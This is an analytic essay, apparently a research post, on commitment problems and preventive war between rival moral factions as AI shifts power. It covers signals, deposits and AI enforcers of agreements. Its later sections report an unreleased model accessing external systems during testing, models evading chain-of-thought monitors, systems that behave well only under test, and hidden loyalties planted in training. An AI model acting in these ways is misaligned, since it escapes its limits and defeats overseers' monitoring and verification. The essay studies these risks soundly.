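A state cannot give up other sources of power, such as skill and knowledge. Chadefaux thinks this matters less than it seems, because skill wins wars only in combination with material resources, and the state can compensate by giving up more of those. A faction with better algorithms could likewise run fewer chips. But if its algorithms became twice as efficient every year, it would have to halve its computing power every year to keep its capabilities constant, and its rivals would have to trust its claims about how efficient the algorithms were.

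Finally, leaders have to persuade their own side to accept such concessions. Many right-wing politicians and army officers in Japan thought Prime Minister Hamaguchi had committed treason by signing the London Naval Agreement, and in 1930 someone tried to assassinate him. Members of a moral movement might react just as badly, because they want power for the sake of animals or forests and may feel that their leaders have no right to bargain it away.

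### Build-ups that rivals can see

If a declining side can watch its rival's preparations, it may be able to prevent the shift in power without any agreement. The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro made this argument in 2014, and Kocher explains it in *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*. Debs and Monteiro argue that power shifts large and fast enough to threaten peace nearly always come from a decision to build new weapons, since differences in economic growth are too gradual. In the 1980s Japan and Germany were catching up with the United States economically, but they chose not to build powerful militaries, and Washington never treated them as a threat.

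Weapons take time to build, so a state won't start if it knows that a stronger rival can see the work and attack before it is complete. Suppose the ecologists' chance of winning will stay at 0.7 unless the welfarists spend 0.1 on a project that would cut it to 0.2. Suppose also that each side normally gets a share equal to its chance of winning. Without the project, the welfarists get 0.3 in each of two periods, or 0.6 in total. If they start it and the ecologists notice, the ecologists attack, and the welfarists get 0.55 − 0.1 = 0.45. If the ecologists don't notice, the welfarists get 0.3 + 0.8 − 0.1 = 1.0. The welfarists will therefore not start the project if the ecologists are sure to notice, but they will risk it if the chance of being noticed is below about 73 percent.

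Secrecy also endangers welfarists who have built nothing. Holding off gives the ecologists 1.4 if there is no project and 0.9 if there is one, while attacking gives them 1.35, so they attack if they think the chance of a project is above 10 percent. Debs and Monteiro conclude that if power shifts only through such choices, preventive war requires uncertainty about what the other side is doing.

Their main case is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which aimed to stop a nuclear programme that turned out not to exist. A commenter on Kocher's post quotes an objection by the political scientist David Lake, who asks where the uncertainty was when everyone in the Bush administration was convinced that Iraq was developing such weapons. If Lake is right, the administration was confident and wrong, a situation the theory doesn't really describe. The case would still support the practical point,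 because better evidence about Iraq's programme would have removed the stated reason for war.

This argument applies to only some of the ways AI could shift power. Building a data centre is a slow and visible choice, but improving an algorithm is a hidden one. Changing the values of an AI system that millions of people already use requires no construction, so it might be finished before anyone could object.

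Other shifts are by-products of ordinary progress. A company that improves its AI to win customers may enrich shareholders who mostly favour one faction. The ecologists couldn't deter such a shift without asking the company to stop improving its product. And if they can foresee the whole shift, Krainin's result about slow shifts gives them a reason to act early.

Deterrence also requires someone able to carry out the threat. Moral factions have no armies. They can sue, lobby or campaign against a new data centre, which may be enough to block a building permit but not to stop a global shift in power. Debs and Monteiro's argument is therefore more reassuring about rival states and their computing power than about moral factions that gain influence through markets and persuasion.

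### Promising restraint before gaining overwhelming power

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider what the United States could do if it was likely to develop extremely powerful AI well before its rivals. They doubt that this lead would necessarily bring a decisive strategic advantage. But a rival that feared such an advantage might attack first, so the United States would benefit from showing that it would not use its power to threaten other countries' survival, which Patell and Guest call "trampling".

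They describe two obstacles. The power shift problem is that the promiser will be far stronger and richer when the promise has to hold, so a penalty that looks enormous today may be trivial by then. The type shift problem is that even a sincere promiser's aims may change, because new leaders take over or because the old ones become more aggressive once domination is within reach.

Their appendices describe a simple game. The promiser is either restrained, and gains nothing from using a decisive advantage against its rival, or aggressive, and gains V_D from doing so. It knows which it is, but its rival does not. The promiser can send a signal, which reduces its own payoff by m. The rival then decides whether to start a preventive war, in which each side loses c. If the rival holds off, the promiser gains its decisive advantage and decides whether to use it. If it does, the rival loses V_B,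 which is more than c.

Patell and Guest consider four kinds of costly signal, which differ in when the promiser pays and whether it can avoid paying.

| Signal | When the promiser pays | Can it make an aggressive promiser hold back? |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands (such as a public vow) | Later, only if it breaks its promise | Yes, if m is at least V_D |
| Sunk cost (such as money spent now) | Now, whatever it does later | No |
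| Instalment cost (such as a fixed yearly expense) | Later, whatever it does | No |
| Reducible cost (such as a refundable deposit) | Now, but it gets the money back if it keeps its promise | Yes, if m is at least V_D |

Sunk and instalment costs don't make a promise of restraint credible, because they don't change what the promiser gains by breaking it. An aggressive state that has spent a billion dollars on gestures of peace has lost the money whether or not it attacks, and attacking still leaves it better off by V_D. Other states also can't infer restraint from its willingness to pay. An aggressive state has more to gain from avoiding preventive war than a restrained one, since it gets both peace now and the chance to dominate later, so it will pay any price that a restrained state would.

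Tied hands and deposits can work because the rising side loses something if it breaks its promise. If that loss is at least V_D, both types will send the signal and then keep the promise. The rival still doesn't know which type it faces, but this no longer matters as long as the penalty remains in force.

The same condition applies to the welfarists. In the original two-period example, they could gain 0.10 by going back on their promise of 0.35, so a deposit of 0.10 that they would forfeit by fighting would be enough to make them keep it. If they expected a decisive advantage and could take everything at no cost, the deposit would have to be 0.35. The main difficulty arises when the present holds only 1 percent of the stake. The ecologists then need about 0.65 of the whole to keep the peace, nearly all of it in the future. Welfarists with a decisive advantage would gain about 0.64 by taking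 it back, so the deposit would have to be worth 64 times everything in use today.

### What a rival can tolerate

Patell and Guest also show that if a restrained promiser has a probability p of undergoing a type shift and turning aggressive, the rival holds off only if p is at most c/V_B. Suppose the ecologists have a deal that gives them 0.7 of the future, while fighting is worth 0.65 to them. Fighting would leave them 0.05 worse off than the deal (c), and they would lose the whole 0.7 if the welfarists later turned on them (V_B). They can therefore tolerate a risk of about 7 percent. Over a very long promise, even a small risk per decade would add up to more than this. If the welfarists had a 1 percent chance of turning hostile in each decade, the total risk would pass 7 percent after about 75 years.

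The limit also explains why Patell and Guest are more hopeful about real states than their models might suggest. A rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, and that it would want to trample anyone. If the rival gives each of these a 50 percent chance, the combined risk is 12.5 percent. If diplomacy and public commitments lowered the last chance to 20 percent, the combined risk would fall to 5 percent, which is below the limit in the example. So the signal doesn't have to be perfect, or permanent if rivals expect to catch up.

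This hope is much weaker when the promiser is a moral faction, because its rivals already know that it wants what it is promising not to take. Reassuring them about what the welfarists want therefore does little good. The last chance in the combined risk is then close to 1, and the total is about 25 percent.

It remains uncertain whether the rising side would keep its word even if it wanted to break it. Many moral views condemn breaking promises, and a faction that has for decades kept promises that were hard to keep has given some evidence that it is sincere. This may be the one respect in which a moral faction is easier to trust than a state. But a faction that judged everything by its effects on the far future might keep many small promises to build a reputation, so that others would believe a large one that it could later break.

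Reputation also affects factions differently than it affects national leaders. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign enemy. A moral faction, by contrast, depends on members who joined for ethical reasons. Some would leave if it cheated, though others might forgive a broken promise that spared billions of animals.

The type shift problem is also worse in a movement than in a government. A new president inherits the last one's treaties, along with officials and courts that expect him to keep them. If the welfarists' leaders sign a deal that their more radical members hate, those members can found a new organisation that isn't bound by it. To guard against this, the deal would have to bind whoever controls the computing power or the AI systems.

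### Guarantees and deposits

To avoid relying on incentives, the United States could try to make trampling impossible. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. The country might, for instance, build only AI systems that lack the necessary capabilities, or systems that refuse to help even if the government orders them to. (AI systems that enforce agreements would be a more ambitious version of the same idea.)

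They list serious difficulties. Developers can't yet make AI systems refuse such requests reliably, and anyone with access to a model's internal parameters can easily undo the training. Rivals would have to check the known systems and make sure no secret ones exist. An AI system doing ordinary science might invent something usable as a weapon. Each system would also have to refuse to help build a successor without the same guarantee, and that requirement might permanently lock in a badly chosen principle.

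Moral factions would need guarantees that cover much more than violence. Sovereignty gives states a fairly clear boundary, since an invasion is easy to recognise. The ecologists also have to worry that the welfarists will outvote them, buy up their land or persuade their children. No AI developer could simply forbid its system to do these things, because they are also part of normal politics. The system would have to distinguish a fair argument from a breach of the agreement, and the two factions would probably disagree about which was which.

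A deposit avoids some of these problems. Under what Patell and Guest call escrow, the United States would place assets with a third party and lose them if it broke its promise. If the assets were returned on a fixed date, the United States could wait until then to break it. Patell and Guest therefore suggest AI chips, which the United States could keep abroad indefinitely and use remotely, while the host country could seize or destroy them. An aggressive power might try to capture the chips, but it would have to attack its victim and the host country at the same time.

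The deposit still has to be large enough, and economic growth would shrink its relative value. Patell and Guest speculate that a country could pledge things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as treasured historical artefacts, or add to the deposit as it grows richer. Moral factions might find this easier in one respect, because they care intensely about particular things. Ecologists, for example, could pledge the only surviving samples of an extinct species. But welfarists care most about the absence of suffering, so their obvious pledge would be a threat to cause suffering, which no decent custodian should agree to hold.

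A faction would also need a custodian that it couldn't later control. For small disputes, a court or a bank is enough. If the winner will control the courts and banks, the custodian has to be outside the country or strong enough to resist the winner, and there may be no such custodian once one faction has a decisive advantage.

Two further proposals would build the restraint into machines. "Active shields" are weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. "Automatic degradation" would disable a country's own data centres or weapons if it struck first. Patell and Guest see a loose precedent in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which United Nations sanctions would return automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted otherwise. Both mechanisms need sensors that neither side can fool. Most moral factions own no weapons, but a company's charter could work similarly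 by transferring board seats to the ecologists if anyone altered a protected rule. Its reliability would depend on how reliably the law enforced it.

The side that fears decline could also make promises. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes that the United States and China formally commit not to attack each other's AI projects. He concedes that the two countries trust each other too little for such promises to be enough, and relies more on resilience, which includes hiding, dispersing and defending AI infrastructure. In the two-period example, resilience alone can prevent an attack. If better defences reduced the ecologists' chance of winning today from 0.7 to 0.6, a fight would be worth 1.15 to them and peace up to 1.25, so they would not attack. But building the defences would make the ecologists lose power sooner, and if they saw the work under way,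 they might attack before it was finished.

### Restraint that pays

A dominant power may hold back without having promised to, because it gains by doing so. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) applies this idea to a superintelligent AI system that wants resources and doesn't care about people. It can trade with them, take everything they have, or take only part of it. If people can punish theft and find it worthwhile to do so, the system trades. If they can't, but can move to a rival system's territory, it takes only part of what they have so that they don't leave.

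The case closest to a decisive strategic advantage is a single system that people can neither punish nor escape. Thompson argues that it may tax them as a sensible autocrat would, because people who lose everything will produce little afterwards. Let S be what the system gets by taking everything now, s what it can then take in each later period, and T what it gets each period from a moderate tax. If δ is the weight it gives to the next period relative to this one, it prefers the tax when δ(S − s) ≥ S − T. With S = 10, T = 6 and s = 2, it prefers the tax when δ is at least 0.5. Thompson expects a system that could live indefinitely to be patient enough.

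Even a system with only one opportunity to steal may find nothing worth taking if people produce no more than they need to survive. To get more, it has to pay them in advance. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people cannot punish the system, they have nowhere to go, and the system is impatient.

In Thompson's argument, patience protects the weaker side, whereas in Powell's model it makes conflict more likely. The difference is that Thompson's system wants what people will go on producing, so it has a reason to keep them productive. Factions that compete for the far future want mostly matter and energy, which stay useful even when their owners are demoralized. Thompson replies that a superintelligence might leave routine work to people because its own time is better spent elsewhere. That protects people only if the land and energy that keep them alive would not produce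 more under someone else's control.

Moral disagreement weakens the argument further, because the stronger side may object to what the weaker side does with its share. Suppose each period of taxing the ecologists brings the welfarists 6, but the animal suffering in the ecologists' reserves bothers them as much as a loss of 3. The tax is then worth only 3 to them, and they need a δ of at least 0.875 to hold back. If the suffering counts as a loss of 5, the tax is worth only 1, which is less than the 2 they would get each period after taking everything, so they would not hold back however patient they were.

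This kind of restraint may also not be enough to prevent a fight. In the two-period example, the ecologists need 0.35 of the second period. A tax that maximised the welfarists' income might leave the ecologists that much or barely enough to live on, and they have to decide whether to fight before they find out which.

### A pledge that changed under competition

AI companies have already tried to bind themselves publicly. In September 2023 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, introduced a policy on catastrophic risks from its systems. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

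Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026, twenty-nine months after the original, and has an appendix headed "Commitments Related to Competitors". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company dropped its pledge to pause and replaced a fixed trigger with more flexible responses. One executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

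In Patell and Guest's terms, the pledge was an attempt at tying hands. Going back on it presumably hurt Anthropic's reputation, but the company expected to lose more by keeping it. Competition was only part of the stated reasoning. Anthropic (2026) also described the policy as voluntary and said that two years of experience had revealed its shortcomings. Since April, the company has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold it to its public mission, to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. This transfers a little power to the trust, which Chadefaux would regard as more credible than a promise, though the company wrote the rule and has revised the policy repeatedly.

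The episode is weak evidence about promises between moral factions, because the pledge was not part of a bargain. No rival had given anything in return for it or held off from attacking because of it, and the company's competitors would have gained if it had paused. But if the welfarists broke their promise to the ecologists, the ecologists would be harmed and would have strong reason to retaliate while they still could. The pledge looks more like Chadefaux's problem of third parties, in which restraint that might reassure one group gives an advantage to others who have promised nothing.

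One commenter in the online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* complained that an unconditional commitment had become a conditional one. That is a serious loss for anyone who had relied on the original. But a promise to hold back if others do the same is closer to what rival factions would have to agree on, because it gives each of them a reason to join. However, such a promise restrains nobody until enough factions have signed and can check on one another.

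## The view that AI systems will enforce the promises

States normally have no authority above them to enforce their agreements, though some have created one. The American states handed military power to a federal government, and the members of the European Union gave up parts of their sovereignty in exchange for rules that also bind the other members. But rival great powers have never had an institution they would all trust with enough weapons to make them keep their agreements. Some people who think about AI strategy expect AI systems to fill this role.

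Supporters of this view argue that no human institution can guarantee that its staff will follow the same rules in a hundred years. An AI system in control of weapons might be able to guarantee its own conduct for that long, if its makers could fix its rules and everyone else could check them. In the two-period example, such a system would punish the welfarists if they broke their promise of 0.35, so the ecologists would have no reason to attack today. It would also make it possible to enforce the lottery that Powell thought unenforceable, because the loser couldn't start a fight if the enforcer held the weapons. Even factions with directly opposed aims could then make a deal, unless one of them valued its rival's losses for their own sake, because that faction would count the damage from a fight as a benefit.

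By the time leaders had to decide whether to give AI systems control of their armies, they would probably already rely on such systems to run much of the economy and the military. Those same systems could negotiate the deal and explain why it was better than the alternative. Leaders wouldn't need to trust the systems completely, because the deal would only have to be better than a war or than falling hopelessly behind within months.

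A first agreement might cover a single type of weapon. If it held, both sides would want to extend it, because each would still have to guard against whatever it left out. In the earlier example of two factions that each spend 0.15 of the stake on defences in every period, a fight was worth 0.45 to each and peace only 0.35. If an enforcer let both disarm, peace would be worth more than fighting, as long as enforcement took less than 0.05 of the stake from each. Neither side would then want to test again who is stronger, so small agreements would tend to grow into a permanent one.

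### How the enforcement could work

Forethought describes several arrangements that could work together. In the most familiar, both sides grow at the same pace and each retaliates against small breaches by the other. This works only if each side can observe the other's capabilities, no single breach is decisive, and both care enough about future cooperation. The SALT and START treaties on nuclear arsenals worked roughly this way, with satellites and on-site inspections to check compliance.

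Suppose each faction gets 0.5 per period while both keep to the deal. A faction that secretly grows faster gets 0.6 for one period. Its rival then notices, and both get 0.4 in every later period. A faction that gives the next period at least half the weight of the present one will not cheat. But suppose the secret growth has a probability q of being decisive, in which case the cheating faction gets everything, or 1 per period, from then on. Even an extremely patient faction will then keep the deal only if 0.5 is at least q + 0.4(1 − q), so q can be at most one in six.

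The two sides could keep q low by staying vulnerable to each other. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences against nuclear weapons for this reason. Rivals in AI could each leave the other a way to disable their systems, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues called "mutual assured AI malfunction" in 2025. Forethought worries that a state or company could secretly build the technology it needs to break away. The two sides could also limit the deal to, say, twenty years and then renegotiate. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after thirty years, which may have made it easier to sign. But whichever side was stronger at the renewal would demand better terms, so both might race to be stronger by then.

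AI systems could also bind the faction that built them. A faction might put one in charge of retaliation and instruct it to retaliate even when doing so no longer benefited the faction. The Soviet "Dead Hand" system was a crude nuclear version of this. An AI system could be more precise and answer a small breach with a small penalty. A faction could also install a system that would damage the faction itself if it broke the deal. As with a deposit, the damage would have to be at least the 0.10 that the welfarists would gain by breaking their promise. If the system had only an even chance of working, the damage would have to be at least 0.20, which would also double the damage from a false alarm. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, written in 2020, notes that unusual weather has nearly set off nuclear launches by mistake. It also notes that the Soviet Union told outsiders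 little about its automatic system, which would not have helped deterrence.

More ambitiously, the two sides could build an enforcer together, such as an impartial military run by AI systems and strong enough to deter either side. If people ran it, there would be an enormous incentive to capture it. Forethought thinks this problem might be much smaller with AI systems, because the two sides could jointly design the systems' motives to be tamper-proof and easy to verify, though this depends on engineering that doesn't exist yet.

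*Commitment and credibility* considers a more modest body that only judges whether promises are sincere and leaves punishment to others. It would need far more computing power than the AI systems it judged, and it would have to keep growing as they did. Nobody knows how large its advantage would have to be. Biologists still can't explain most of what a roundworm does, even though they have mapped its 302 neurons. A commenter on the post doubts the comparison with the roundworm, because the map doesn't include the strengths of the connections, which engineers would have for an AI system.

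Finally, the two sides could merge functions they now perform separately, so that each came to depend on the other. European countries merged their trade policy and, in many cases, their currencies, partly to make conflict less likely. Forethought mentions a proposal by Goldstein and Peter Salib that rival powers develop the most advanced AI jointly. Ecologists and welfarists who already work for the same companies might set up one AI developer with a shared board. They would then gain new capabilities at the same time, which would prevent some shifts in power.

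Each of these arrangements depends on somebody checking something that a cheat would want to hide.

| Arrangement | What someone has to verify | Who checks | What a breach might look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in step | Each side's computing power, algorithms and weapons | The rival's inspectors and satellites | A secret data centre |
| Systems that bind their makers | That the system the rival inspected is the one in charge | The rival's engineers | The owner retrains the system or cuts off its sensors |
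| Joint enforcer | How the system was trained and who can reach it | Engineers from both sides | One side plants a hidden loyalty during training |
| Merged functions | That neither side keeps a private duplicate | Staff from both sides | One side copies the AI model and leaves |

Forethought is more hopeful than not that some mix of these mechanisms would work, but is fairly unsure. Even if a mechanism works in theory, the people who would have to approve it might find it too strange and untested.

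### Whether the enforcer would arrive in time

An enforcer that arrives after the decisive shift is of little use to the declining faction, because the rising one no longer has a reason to submit to it. In the two-period example, suppose the welfarists hand over everything to the ecologists in the first period while both sides wait for an enforcer. The ecologists will get a total of 1.40 if the enforcer is ready before the shift, since it will guarantee them 0.40 of the second period, but at most 1.25 if it is late. Fighting at once is worth 1.35 to them, so they will wait only if they think the enforcer has at least a two in three chance of being ready in time.

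The welfarists can expect better terms the longer the work takes, so they have a motive to find fault with every design. The ecologists have the opposite motive, to accept an enforcer that nobody has tested properly. *Commitment and credibility* also suggests that early systems could outperform people at most things while still being as opaque as human brains, and that strong commitments might have to wait for successors redesigned to be transparent.

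Defenders of the hopeful view reply that a very large number of trustworthy human-level AI systems might be enough to enforce promises, even without superhuman intelligence. They add that fast change raises the pressure to negotiate, because a side that is about to fall behind can still threaten its rival. But the same pressure could lead that side to attack. The argument works only if AI improves the ability to make deals faster than it improves anyone's chance of taking everything, and its defenders do not show that this will happen.

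### Verification and deception

Reading an AI system's internal parameters doesn't by itself reveal how the system will behave. *Commitment and credibility* adds that even a transparent system could have changed something in the outside world before the inspection. For example, the welfarists might hide an older copy of their system before letting the ecologists' engineers inspect the current one. The ecologists would also need AI tools for the inspection, and would have to ask who built them.

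One commenter on the post is more optimistic and thinks it may be easier to scrutinise a neural network than to hide intentions in it. Another suggests that each side could test a copy of the other's system in invented situations, including some in which it could betray the side testing it. This would catch a system that betrayed them during the test, but one that recognised the test might behave well until a real opportunity came. Factions could also use a third group as an intermediary. If the ecologists trusted a group whose AI systems resembled their own, and that group had a long history with the welfarists, it could vouch for each side to the other.

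Verification doesn't have to be perfect, since the ecologists could tolerate a risk of about 7 percent that a deal would leave them with nothing. But the combined risk that an AI enforcer fails through sabotage, capture, error or anything else has to stay within that 7 percent over the whole life of the agreement.

Small agreements are not necessarily a safe way to build trust either, since a faction may keep them only to make others believe a larger promise that it means to break. *Commitment and credibility* makes the same point about contests in which the stakes keep rising, but a commenter replies that the parties could agree in their early deals to settle the important questions through many small decisions rather than a few large ones. This would help only where the factions can divide what they are competing for into small pieces.

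### Threats and commitment races

A device that makes promises credible can also make threats and extreme demands credible. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies how to prevent catastrophic conflict between AI systems, imagines two systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of some resource. Because each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before either learns that the other has done so.

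The temptation to lock in a demand can be strong. In the one-period example, the ecologists' share could be anything between 0.65 and 0.75. Suppose the two sides would normally settle on 0.70. The ecologists could instead lock in a demand for 0.74, or the welfarists could lock in a demand for 0.34, which would leave the ecologists 0.66. A side that locks in alone gets what it demands, but if both lock in, they fight. By locking in, a side gains 0.04 if the other has not done so and loses only 0.01 if the other has, because fighting is barely worse than giving in. Each side therefore does better by locking in unless it thinks the other is more than 80 percent likely to do the same. In one equilibrium, each side locks in with 80 percent probability, so they fight 64 percent of the time, even though neither is mistaken about the odds and power isn't shifting.

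An obvious remedy is for each side to promise to withdraw its demand if it clashes with the other's. The Center on Long-Term Risk doubts that this is enough, because each side may fear that its rival will see the promise and demand more. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* describes more elaborate conditional promises. One of its imaginary AI systems demands everything if it can prove that its rival will give in, and otherwise insists on half and fights if the two disagree. A rival gains nothing by rushing to lock in a demand for 70 percent against such a system. A system can also refuse to learn of its rival's commitments until it is ready to make its own, so that the rival can't influence it by moving first, but this is risky because the rival may do the same.

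Clashing demands don't have to end in disaster. In an example from a commenter on the post, two sides each demand 51 percent, and each destroys some of the other's share in proportion to its own shortfall. Each side would end up with 47 percent.

The Center on Long-Term Risk favours "safe Pareto improvements", which are changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them better off whatever their original strategies. The agents might keep their original demands but agree beforehand to a less destructive way of settling a clash. In one example, two AI systems that fail to agree would still struggle for control, but without setting off a doomsday device. Ecologists and welfarists might similarly agree to settle disputes by lottery instead of sabotage.

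However, making conflict less damaging can lead both sides to demand more. If a fight in the example above reduced each side's payoff by 0.045 instead of 0.05, each would lock in about 89 percent of the time, and the ecologists' expected payoff would fall from 0.668 to about 0.664. A lottery with the same odds as a fight but without the losses would avoid this, since the ecologists would get 0.70 even if both sides always locked in. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore expects agents to join such schemes only if joining doesn't encourage higher demands. It also fears that developers will accidentally rule the schemes out, for example by forbidding an AI system to change its values without human approval even when no human is left to ask. In its experience, current AI models mostly reason poorly about the idea.

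AI enforcement may help promises more than threats. *Commitment and credibility* points out that a complex commitment usually needs the other side's help to verify it, and that the target of a threat can refuse to help. A kidnapper, for example, can't hire a lawyer to draw up an enforceable contract to kill the hostages. Simple automatic devices are the exception, because they suit destructive threats better than detailed trades. Welfarists would be an easy target for such threats, since a rival could threaten to create the suffering they want to prevent.

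### Who gets to sign

An enforcer upholds unfair terms as reliably as fair ones, and the terms will reflect how much power each party has when it signs. If a faction has a 3 percent chance of winning a fight, and fighting would lose it the equivalent of 5 percent of the prize, it would do better to accept nothing than to fight. The others can therefore leave it out of the agreement. Most people and all animals would be in this position. If the AI systems were loyal to political leaders personally, the leaders of the major powers could divide the future among themselves, take what everyone else owned, and have the AI systems enforce the arrangement.

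Defenders reply that an agreement could cover weapons and leave culture and persuasion unrestricted, if the signatories wanted an open future. Some signatories would also bargain for outsiders, as welfarists would for animals. In Forethought's view, two great powers that agreed to share resources would leave more moral diversity than one that took everything. This is a fair reason to prefer a deal to a conquest, but those without power would still have no claim of their own and would depend on the signatories' preferences.

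### Whether AI systems could do the job in late 2026

An enforcer must follow its instructions, and the parties must be able to tell whether it does. In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that an unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal cyber testing at OpenAI. The company responded by tightening permissions and network access across its research systems and pausing its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward.

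In September OpenAI began releasing its GPT-6 Astra model to selected customers. OpenAI's safety overview reports that Astra is less likely overall to violate security and safety restrictions than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra is harder to monitor. Developers check models partly by reading their chain of thought, the text a model writes while working through a problem. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the model card describes a "substantial decrease" in how well this works compared with previous models.

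According to OpenAI's system card, Astra-class models could also evade these monitors under adversarial conditions, a finding that comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to do so. OpenAI saw no sign that Astra concealed reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and thinks the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need less reasoning. This may be fairly reassuring to an ordinary customer, but it is much less so to rival factions, because the side that controls the system may be the one telling it to deceive. OpenAI was also testing its own product, and the tests don't measure how a system would behave when enforcing an agreement between enemies.

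The trend may continue, because it comes partly from how developers choose to build their models. Astra uses looped transformers, which run information through the same layers repeatedly and so allow more reasoning that the model never writes down. The experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard. Such a standard would be the kind of small agreement that the hopeful view starts from. Each company would give up some efficiency if its competitors did too, and the companies would have to find a way to check on one another before any AI system could do it for them.

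## Whether to settle terms before power shifts or after deliberation

Even with a perfect enforcer, the factions would have to decide when to set the terms. If neither the ecologists nor the welfarists know who will win, both may want to settle early as insurance, preferring a guaranteed share of the future to a gamble on all of it. A declining faction also has a reason to fix the terms while it is still strong. If the ecologists' chance of winning is about to fall from 0.7 to 0.2, they want a deal that reflects the 0.7, and the welfarists would rather wait.

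An early agreement that serves as insurance leaves both sides better off, in their own view, when they sign. Fixing terms at today's balance of power mainly moves resources from the rising side to the declining one, and the rising side agrees only if it would otherwise face a fight. The same treaty could serve both purposes, so when a faction calls for an early agreement, its rivals have to guess which one it wants.

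### Settling early as insurance

Forethought's 2026 essay uses an example to argue for early deals. One of two powers will end up with 10,000 units of resources and the other with 1. Suppose each has an even chance of winning. Forethought assumes that both have logarithmic utility, so they value every tenfold increase in their resources equally. In base-10 logarithms, 10,000 units have a utility of 4 and 1 unit has a utility of 0. The gamble therefore has an expected utility of 2, the same as a guaranteed 100 units. Both powers would do better by agreeing in advance to an even split, which would give each about 5,000 units.

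Together the two powers need only 200 of the 10,000 units to prefer a deal, which leaves 9,800 to bargain over. A power that is more likely to win needs more than its rival to accept a deal. If its chance of winning is p, the gamble is worth 10^(4p) units to it and 10^(4(1 − p)) units to its rival, and the gain from a deal is 10,000 minus the sum of those two amounts.

| Favourite's chance of winning | Units the favourite needs | Units the rival needs | Gain from a deal |
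|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 80% | 1,585 | 6 | 8,409 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 3 | 6,016 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1 | 879 |

The gain shrinks because a near-certain winner has almost nothing to insure against. As the favourite's chance of winning rises from 50 to 99 percent, the minimum it would accept rises by about 9,000 units. The rival's minimum falls by only 99 units, because it would already have accepted 100 at even odds. But the gain stays large until one side is far ahead. For example, a power with a 92 percent chance of winning would accept an even split.

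Forethought also argues that both sides should expect the gain from a deal to shrink over time, whatever the odds are now. Good forecasters can't predict which way the odds will move, since they would already have adjusted for it, but they can expect news that will move them. Suppose the favourite's chance is 80 percent and will soon be either 70 or 90 percent, with equal probability. The gain from a deal today is 8,409 units. After the news, it will be 9,353 units if the chance is 70 percent or 6,016 if it is 90 percent, an average of about 7,685.

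The weaker side may do better by settling early than by stalling and hoping for luck. Suppose the two sides always divide the gain equally. Settling today would give the favourite 5,789 units and its rival 4,211. Waiting for the news is worth the equivalent of 6,091 certain units to the favourite and only 3,759 to the rival, so only the rival prefers to settle today. It can still get an early deal by offering the favourite a little more. A split of 6,150 units for the favourite and 3,850 for the rival would leave both better off than waiting.

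The weaker side in this example wants to settle early only because it dislikes risk. Its prospects are as likely to improve as to worsen, so it isn't a declining faction in Fearon's sense. Ecologists who know their strength is about to fall would want to settle early even if they didn't mind risk.

MacAskill and Moorhouse make a simpler version of the argument in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which is that a guaranteed 20 percent of all power and resources is worth more to a country than a 20 percent chance of controlling everything. With Forethought's numbers, the guarantee would be worth 2,000 units and the gamble about 6. They apply the same reasoning within a country. Nearly everyone in the United States might agree today that no small group should be able to take complete control of the government, but once it becomes clear who could do so, those people will resist any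 restriction. Moral factions could agree on such a rule now without settling any moral disputes.

Logarithmic utility may describe governments better than moral factions. Welfarists who count every animal equally might value 10,000 units twice as much as 5,000, in which case they would gain nothing from the certainty of an even split. If both factions valued units this way, settling early would only spare them the losses from the race. If only the welfarists did, settling early would still gain about 4,900 units, because the ecologists would settle for 100, but the welfarists would insist on at least half of the total.

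A faction that doesn't mind risk can also sell insurance. In another of Forethought's examples, Annie and Bob will each own 100 units if the future is rich and 10 if it is poor, and the two outcomes are equally likely. Annie cares only about her average, while Bob has logarithmic utility. Bob promises Annie 30 units if the future is rich, and she promises him 8 if it is poor. The trade raises Annie's average from 55 to 66, and Bob's uncertain holdings become worth about 35 certain units to him, up from about 32.

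Forethought compares such deals to a thought experiment by the economist John Harsanyi, in which people choose the rules of a society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position they will have in it. If they maximise expected utility, they choose rules that are good for everyone on the whole. Forethought admits that the veil is only partial for early deals. This matters a lot for moral factions, because they know what they believe even if they don't know who will win. Ecologists behind this partial veil would protect themselves against losing, but would have no reason to protect the animals.

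### Once the winner is known

All of these gains come from not knowing who will win. Suppose the ecologists and the welfarists agree on an even split, and the welfarists then gain a decisive strategic advantage. The welfarists can keep the deal and have 5,000 units or break it and have 10,000. They valued the deal highly as insurance when they signed it, but they no longer need insurance. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* concedes that once superintelligence is developed, the winner will have no incentive to share. A reader of Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a summary of the 2026 essay, objected that stronger parties have often broken earlier deals throughout history.

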